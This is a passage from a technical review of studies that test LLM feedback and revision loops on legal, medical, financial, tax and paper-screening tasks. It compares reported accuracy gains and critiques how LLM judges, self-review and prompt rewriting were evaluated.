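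Qian and colleagues compared GANDR with five other systems on 185 items from two public collections of legal tasks. All six used the same 30-billion-parameter open model, collection of passages and citation instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 checked each conclusion against a reference answer, and its scores correlated at 0.85 with those of two law-trained annotators. Fixed code checked that every citation pointed to a passage the system had received. Strict accuracy counts only answers that passed both checks. The last column shows strict accuracy when the code also accepted citations with formatting mistakes.

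| System | Right conclusion | Strict accuracy | Strict, format forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.3 | 38.4 | 56.2 |
| Structured prompt with a self-check list | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Plain prompt with better search | 60.5 | 43.2 | 60.0 |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| Plan, draft, review and rewrite in one context | 51.4 | 21.6 | 38.4 |
| GANDR | 71.9 | 70.8 | 71.9 |

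The fifth system reviews and rewrites its own draft every time, and it did worse than the plain prompt on all three measures. Its most common error was adding suffixes or brackets to citation labels that the search had supplied correctly. The review step then approved the altered labels because it ran in the same conversation that had produced them. The system ran on the software's default settings, so a carefully tuned version might do better.

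**Where GANDR's lead came from.** GANDR's loop hardly ever ran, so nearly every answer it issued was a first draft. The strongest rival also issued first drafts, using the same drafting prompt with a six-line self-check list added at the end. Accepting a first draft doesn't improve it, so GANDR's 11.3-point lead must come almost entirely from leaving out those six lines, or from chance. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt change may explain part of the lead, and their counts suggest it explains most of it.

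More than half of the lead also came from one field. GANDR got all 20 employment questions right, and its rival got 9. On the other 165 questions GANDR was ahead by 10, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.17). Removing a field after seeing the results is not a fair test of the system, but it shows how much the average depends on a few questions. The rival did better on constitutional law, with 16 of 20 right against GANDR's 11. With stronger models, GANDR's overall lead shrank to 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 3.2 for GPT-5.4, with one run each.

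**Forcing the loop to run.** The researchers also tested an earlier version of GANDR that accepted a draft only if the critic had verified at least 95 percent of its claims. A draft with fewer than 20 claims was therefore rejected if the critic failed to verify one. Drafts from the two OpenAI models averaged between five and nine claims, so a typical draft passed only if the critic, which makes mistakes, verified every claim.

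| | Normal rule | 95 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted in round one | 98.6% | 3.6% |
| Runs never approved | 1.4% | 92.7% |
| Right conclusion | 71.9% | 49.2% |
| Strict accuracy | 70.8% | 48.1% |

Strict accuracy fell by 22.7 points, a net loss of 42 of the 185 questions. Refusals did not cause the drop, because the scores count the final text of every answer, including the unapproved ones. Accuracy on the conclusion alone fell by just as much, so the rewrites changed the legal result and not only the citations. The rewrites must have broken many more answers than they repaired, as the repair and breakage formula predicts when an assessor rejects too many good drafts. A 30-billion-parameter model may also be poor at revising, so stronger models would probably lose less accuracy.

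The critic's verdicts help explain the damage. Judged against the two law-trained annotators, it flagged 88 percent of the faulty claims (recall), and 80 percent of the claims it flagged were faulty (precision), for an F1 score of 0.84. But its exact labels matched the annotators' only 45.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. Of the 35 claims it labeled as citing the wrong source, the annotators agreed on only 15. A drafter acting on the other 20 labels would have been trying to fix the wrong fault or one that did not exist.

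The sample also inflated the recall figure. It contained equal numbers of each of the critic's four verdicts, so approved claims, 11 of which the annotators questioned, made up only a quarter of it. If the critic approved 60 percent of the claims in ordinary drafts, its recall would be about 63 percent. Both annotators were also collaborators on the project.

**Revision that keeps the first answers.** Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had better results in *Unilaw-R1*, a Chinese study with a different design, in which the loop revises the text of the answer but not the prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on legal reasoning and tested it on 800 multiple-choice questions from China's national judicial exam.

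1. The model writes ten answers to the question, each with its reasoning.
2. An assessor scores the reasoning on each option out of 10 and explains what is wrong with any option that scores below 6.
3. A reviser rewrites the weak answers using that feedback.
4. A separate scoring model ranks the ten original and ten revised answers together, and the system keeps the best ten.
5. After up to three rounds, the most common answer among the remaining ten wins.

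The assessor and the reviser are both Qwen2.5 7B, the general-purpose model that the researchers trained further to make Unilaw-R1. Neither has access to the answer key. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | One correct option (426) | Several correct options (374) | All 800 | All 800, without legal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 53.8 | 23.2 | 39.5 | 29.9 |
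| Best of ten, by scoring model | 62.3 | 25.7 | 45.2 | 32.5 |
| Most common answer | 56.8 | 33.1 | 45.7 | 34.6 |
| Loop, one round | 65.5 | 33.4 | 50.5 | 35.6 |
| Loop, three rounds | 65.7 | 34.3 | 51.0 | 35.9 |

These results were graded against the exam's own answer key, so the loop could not inflate them by producing answers that its assessor merely rated highly. One round scored 4.8 points higher than choosing the most common answer, and two more rounds added only half a point, or four questions.

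The comparison is still not quite fair to the simpler methods. The loop uses the scoring model and then takes a vote, while each simpler method does only one of these. The scoring model works best on questions with one correct option, and voting works best on questions with several. Using the better simple method for each type would give about 48.6 percent, about 2 points behind the loop. The loop also makes more model calls, since each round adds ten assessments and up to ten rewrites. The comparison lacks a test that draws 20 or 30 independent answers, keeps the best ten by score and takes a vote. Without the legal training, the loop's lead over voting was only 1 point, or eight questions.

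Even so, Cai and colleagues' loop did not lower accuracy, whereas forced rewriting in GANDR did. One likely reason is that GANDR replaces the old draft with the new one even if the new one is worse. In the loop, a rewrite must outrank the original and then win a vote to become the answer.

### A patent attorney's scores

Among the 2026 studies, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having a practising lawyer grade a loop's output. Its system, built at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, turns scientific reports into draft patent applications. An LLM judge scores each draft from 1 to 10 on five dimensions and writes a report with recommendations, which the drafting model uses to revise the application. In the control condition, the same model gets only a request to improve the draft.

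The table shows the judge's average scores over nine inventions for two reasoning settings, Instant and Extra-High.

| Setting | First draft | Four generic revisions | Four revisions with the judge's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Generic revision produced 70 percent of the gain at the Instant setting and about half at Extra-High. The judge's report added roughly 0.4 points at both settings, but the same judge also gave the scores.

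To check the judge's scores, a patent attorney scored 22 of the drafts on the same five dimensions. Disclosure means how fully the application describes the invention, and prosecution resilience means how well it would withstand objections from the patent office.

| Dimension | Correlation with attorney | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
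| Filing readiness | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Prosecution resilience | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The judge generally scored drafts higher than the attorney did. On every dimension except claim strength, the average absolute difference between their scores equals the average amount by which the judge's scores were higher, so the judge must have scored practically every draft at least as high as the attorney did. A threshold of 7 on the judge's scores would correspond to about 5 on the attorney's.

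The high overall correlation of 0.72 depends mainly on figures and disclosure. The judge gave almost no useful guidance on prosecution resilience, so raising that score in a loop would not reliably produce a stronger application. Claim strength matters a great deal because claims define what a patent protects, but its low correlation is harder to interpret. The judge and the attorney differed by only 0.32 points on average, and if the drafts' claims were all about equally strong, the correlation could be low even though the scores were close.

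The sample is small and relies on one attorney. Koike-Akino and colleagues do not report whether the attorney preferred the revised drafts to the first ones, and they warn that a higher judge score does not establish that an expert would see an improvement.

### The six studies compared

| Study | What the loop revises | Who assesses | Comparison | Result | Loop isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
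| Zhang and colleagues | Query prompt | Scoring module with five weighted dimensions | Model alone | Experts' citation score rose from 0.61 to 0.79 | No |
| Wahidur and colleagues | User's question | GPT-4 | Retrieval with specially trained models | The loop's own measures rose from 70% to 80% | No |
| Elganayni and colleagues | Standing prompt | One of two LLM judges | Original prompt, same model | Judge's score rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points | Yes, but no lawyer graded the test |
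| Qian and colleagues | Query prompt | Fixed code, with an LLM critic | Same system with forced rewriting | Strict accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1% | Largely |
| Cai and colleagues | Answer text | Qwen2.5 7B | Most common answer | Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 50.5% | Partly, since the loop used more computing |
| Koike-Akino and colleagues | Patent draft | LLM judge | Generic revision | Judge's score rose by about 0.4 more out of 10 | Yes, but only the judge scored the gain |

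The Yunnan study is the only one in which human experts found a large improvement, but it can't show that the loop caused it. Of the studies that isolate the loop's effect, only the one by Cai and colleagues found a gain when answers were graded independently of the loop's assessor, using a multiple-choice answer key. Wahi's contract-review loops produced a small gain on held-out data, and unaided revision produced small gains on RefineBench's law problems.

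None of the six studies reports repairs and breakages separately. Qian and colleagues could probably do so most easily, by comparing each first draft under the 95 percent rule with its final rewrite. The exam questions are also easier than legal practice in that they have known answers, and GANDR's passages came from a collection that included each question's own source material. Qian and colleagues say that their results do not extend to open legal research, where the system has to find the governing authority before anyone can check whether the answer follows it.

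## Results in medicine and other professions

Many professional tasks outside law have reference answers, such as the correct option in a medical exam, the symptoms a clinician marked in a hospital note or the figure on a line of a tax return. Researchers can score a loop against these answers without relying on its assessor. Advice to patients has no reference answers, and the evidence there is weaker.

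### Medical exams: self-criticism alone

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested a loop that uses no outside information. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini reasons step by step and picks an option. The same model then reviews its reasoning for medical and logical errors and either accepts the answer or writes a new one, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of first answers and of answers from the loop that match the answer key. The last column gives the difference as a number of questions.

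| Questions | Model | First answer | After self-review | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exams (1,273) | GPT-4o | 87.8 | 88.8 | +13 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 74.8 | 76.0 | +15 |
| Spanish specialist exams (244) | GPT-4o | 91.4 | 90.6 | −2 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 79.1 | 79.1 | 0 |
| Questions on research abstracts (500) | GPT-4o | 70.8 | 69.0 | −9 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 71.6 | 69.6 | −10 |

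Across all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o had a net gain of about two correct answers and GPT-4o mini about five. GPT-4o accepted its first answer on more than 85 percent of the questions in each set, and accuracy usually settled after a few rounds. Both models date from 2024, but Lee and colleagues found similarly small gains from unaided revision in 2025 models.

### Finance: with and without the right answers

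*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a finance experiment that tested how much a loop depends on seeing correct answers. Its method, ACE, builds a standing prompt as a list of short items. After each attempt at a question, one model call draws a lesson, another turns the lesson into a few new items, and fixed code merges them into the list.

The list format addresses a failure in an earlier system, where a model rewrote the whole prompt each time. In a test of software agents, one rewrite shrank the prompt from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent reached with no added notes.

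The finance test has one task in which the model tags items in company filings with one of 139 labels, and another in which it calculates figures from financial data. ACE either revised the prompt on training questions and then froze it, or kept revising it during the test, answering each question before learning from it. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role.

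| Prompt | Loop sees correct answers? | Tagging | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Revised by GEPA, then frozen | Yes | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| Revised by ACE, then frozen | Yes | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Revised by ACE, then frozen | No | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Revised by ACE during the test | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Revised by ACE during the test | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Without correct answers, ACE barely improved tagging when it revised the prompt before the test, and made it worse when it revised during the test. The researchers attribute this to misleading lessons added to the prompt. ACE kept most of its gain on the calculation task, perhaps because a model can redo a sum and notice a slip, while choosing among 139 labels depends on conventions it may not know, but the paper does not test this explanation. The last row of the table is the closest to live use.

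### Tax: a loop with an exact check

In *Law And Order* (2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues apply a feedback loop to program code instead of a prompt. A model translates US tax forms and their instructions into a program with one function for each cell of a form. The system runs the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and compares every cell with the correct value. The model rewrites any function whose result is wrong, and the system tests the program again until all the cells match.

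The researchers then tested the finished program on returns written by certified public accountants that had not been used in the loop. They compared three methods: a single translation, general self-debugging based on the results of running the program, and the cell-by-cell repair described above. The table gives the percentage of returns that were fully correct.

| Model | Single pass | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
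|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Self-debugging and cell-by-cell repair both beat a single pass by a wide margin for most models. Cell-by-cell repair gives more precise feedback, but it was not reliably better than self-debugging. It helped GPT-5.5 far more and three other models less. Qwen got about 55 percent of cells right with every method and never completed a return, so exact feedback is of little use to a model that cannot write the program.

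The paper mainly compares the full system, which scored 100 percent, with the best model alone, which scored 66 percent. That model, GPT-6, worked out each return directly, with web search but no program. GPT-6 scored 95 percent when it wrote the program in a single pass, so the loop added only the last five points. Those points may represent two returns, because the percentages in the table fit a test of 40 returns better than the 51 the paper describes.

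### Hospital notes: when the prompt meets new cases

Overfitting may be worse when the condition a prompt looks for is rare. Cagan, Fard and colleagues tested this at Massachusetts General Hospital (*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, 2026). Their system, Pythia, decides whether a hospital note records a given symptom. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes. Pythia used 200 to revise its prompt, and the researchers held out the rest.

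The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom. In each of seven rounds, Llama 3.1 70B explained either the missed cases or the false alarms and rewrote the prompt to prevent them. The table gives F1 scores on the held-out notes. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, where 1 is perfect.

| Symptom | Share of notes | Round 1 | Round 7 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
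| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |

All three prompts were worse after seven rounds than after one. A rewrite that cut false alarms made the prompt too strict, the next one, meant to recover the missed cases, made it too loose, and this pattern continued. For brain fog, the share of cases detected ranged from none to all. Only about six of the 200 held-out notes recorded brain fog, so a single note changes that share by about 17 points. In rounds 3 and 6 the brain fog prompt detected no cases, yet its accuracy was 95 to 97 percent, because a prompt that always answers "no" is right about 97 percent of the time.

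Pythia already had a form of rollback. If a rewrite lowered the score on the notes used for revision, the next rewrite started from the earlier prompt. The researchers then added an agent that told the system to change direction whenever progress stalled. For brain fog, adding this agent produced the highest F1 on the revision notes, 0.47, but an F1 of zero on the held-out notes.

Keeping whichever prompt scored best on the revision notes worked better. But that prompt came from round 1 for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds contributed nothing to the final result. Cagan and colleagues report that this version beat an expert keyword list on brain fog by 331 percent, but the list had flagged every note. They also conclude that the instability gets worse as a symptom gets rarer. Brain fog fits that pattern, but shortness of breath, the most common of the three, lost more than chest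 pain did.

A different disease rate can also make a prompt's flags less reliable, even if the prompt has not changed. Suppose a prompt detects 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other notes. If 23 percent of notes record the symptom, about 70 percent of the flagged notes are real cases. If only 3 percent of notes record it, that share falls to about 20 percent. A clinic that takes over a prompt from a specialist hospital could see this drop even if the prompt's detection and false-flag rates are the same in both places.

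Revised prompts sometimes carry over to new hospitals. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used GEPA on MEDEC, a benchmark in which each note is either correct or contains one medical error that annotators inserted. The loop used 2,189 notes for feedback and 574 to choose between prompts, all based on exam questions. The feedback included the faulty sentence and its correction. The researchers tested the final prompts on 597 similar notes and on 328 real notes from University of Washington hospitals, and compared them with the prompt published with the benchmark. They scored answers against the dataset's labels. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the seven models.

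| Model | Exam-style notes, original prompt | Revised | Hospital notes, original prompt | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 57.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2 | 70.0 | 53.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.5 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 50.3 |

The larger models gained more on the hospital notes than on the kind of notes the loop had learned from. With the original prompt, models reported too many errors, and Qwen3 32B flagged errors in 76.2 percent of the correct exam-style notes. GEPA's prompts instructed the models to be conservative and to treat acceptable variations in practice as correct. This reduced false alarms but made the models miss a few more errors. The advice applies at any hospital, which probably explains why it transferred. The loop also had thousands of labelled notes, while Pythia had 200, only a handful of them with brain fog.

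The gain looks smaller against other simple options. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 71.9 percent on the hospital notes with the original prompt, would have achieved nearly as much there as revising GPT-5's prompt. Myles and colleagues also did not test adding a sentence about acceptable variations to the original prompt by hand. Both prompts also include a guarantee that the note has at most one error, which real notes rarely come with.

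### Screening papers: the cost of a missed study

To produce a systematic review, which pools the research on a medical question, people first read thousands of abstracts to find the few that qualify. Missing a relevant study is much worse than reading an irrelevant one, so a single overall score can be misleading.

In *Iterative Prompt Refinement via Knowledge Alignment*, Kuiper tested a loop called IMAPR on a review of migraine trials at the Erasmus Medical Center, for which experts had found 179 relevant studies among 5,730 records. Kuiper used half of the records to revise the prompt and half to test it, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. When a prediction is wrong, the system collects the model's confidence, its reasons and a list of the inclusion criteria it overlooked, and the model edits the prompt. The number of rounds is not fixed. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores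 for relevant and irrelevant papers, and the share of relevant papers found. The last column assumes 90 relevant papers in the test half.

| Prompt | Macro-F1 | Relevant papers found | Missed, out of about 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.439 | 98.9% | 1 |
| Best of 50 generated prompts | 0.496 | 27.9% | 65 |
| IMAPR, revised with correct labels | 0.582 | 96.2% | 3 |
| IMAPR, then revised further without labels | 0.596 | 93.9% | 5 or 6 |

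The prompt chosen from 50 candidates had a better overall score than the human-written one but missed most of the relevant studies. IMAPR's tradeoff is more reasonable. Based on the scores, the human-written prompt would have sent reviewers roughly 1,100 irrelevant abstracts and IMAPR's roughly 500, but IMAPR's would have missed two or three more relevant studies. Further revision without labels spared reviewers perhaps 60 more abstracts but missed another two studies.

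During training, IMAPR accepts an edit only if macro-F1 rises and the share of relevant papers found does not fall. This safeguard is weak because IMAPR checks it on the last 50 abstracts, which would contain one or two relevant papers on average. The list of overlooked criteria seems to matter more. Without it, macro-F1 stayed at 0.583, but the share of relevant papers found dropped to 86.1 percent and varied widely between runs.

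Gains also depended on the model. Across seven models, macro-F1 rose most for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and fell slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.661 to 0.652. GPT-4o found more of the relevant papers with the revised prompt, though the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Kuiper tested the prompts on the unseen half of the same review, so the results do not show how well the prompts would work on a review of another disease.

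### Open clinical text

A discharge summary or a reply to a patient can be good in many ways, so people or judges have to score it. The most informative example is *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which compares the first and final versions of a prompt on the same newborn intensive-care patients, using a rubric that clinicians defined. Omissions fell from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient (*p* = 0.028). Unsupported statements fell from 0.095 to 0.072 per patient, which could be chance, and contradictions did not change. Scores for accuracy, completeness, coherence, usefulness for action and safety were already above 0.91 for the first version and rose by 0.006 to 0.022, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

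*Enhancing Clinical Decision Support with Adaptive Iterative Self-Query Retrieval* reports a larger gain on questions about recovery after nose surgery. The model restates each question in a standard clinical form that names the patient group, intervention, comparison, outcome and time period, then critiques and refines its own query. Compared with plain retrieval, the mean accuracy score rose from 1.63 to 2.40, and the share of relevant material retrieved rose from 40 to 100 percent. Both the restatement and the refinement changed the search results, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the refinement loop.

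Two studies of chatbots in men's health and urology show why the choice of questions matters. *The doctors of the future* gave ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini a corrective prompt only on the 9 to 18 questions each had answered poorly. Average scores on those questions rose from 3.37 to 7.37 for GPT-4o and from 3.30 to 4.84 for ChatGPT-4. *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models* did the same with four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and answers that had first scored below 10 out of 30 gained 2.1 to 6.2 points on average.

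Neither design can detect whether revision makes good answers worse, because the good answers never got a second attempt. Some of the rise would occur even without useful feedback, because answers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the next time if scores vary by chance.

Loops that revise prompts for open-ended text can also rely solely on a judge's assessment. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), a program called DSPy revised prompts for writing clinical consultation templates until the scores stopped improving. The assessor, built on OpenAI's o3, deducted points for missing elements and excess length.

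These studies use different scales and controls, so the size of their gains on checkable tasks and on open text cannot be compared fairly. The kind of gain does seem to differ. The discharge summaries improved mainly by leaving less out, while the error-detection and screening prompts improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

### Comparison with law

In medical exams, as in law, a model reviewing its own work without new information gained very little. Gains in law, where most loops relied on an LLM judge, were smaller or harder to confirm than the best ones in finance and tax, where the loop could compare its output with correct answers. Tax forms also state law, so the difference depends less on the profession than on whether someone has already worked out the right result for enough cases.

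The useful instructions also differed. In the Swiss law exam study, prompts full of prohibitions gained less than prompts that gave the model a structure. In the medical notes, much of the gain came from telling the model what not to flag. An exam essay loses marks for omissions, while the model checking notes had been flagging errors that weren't there. A law firm that uses a loop to flag risky clauses is closer to the hospital's situation, and if those clauses are rare, it can expect the instability that Pythia had with brain fog.
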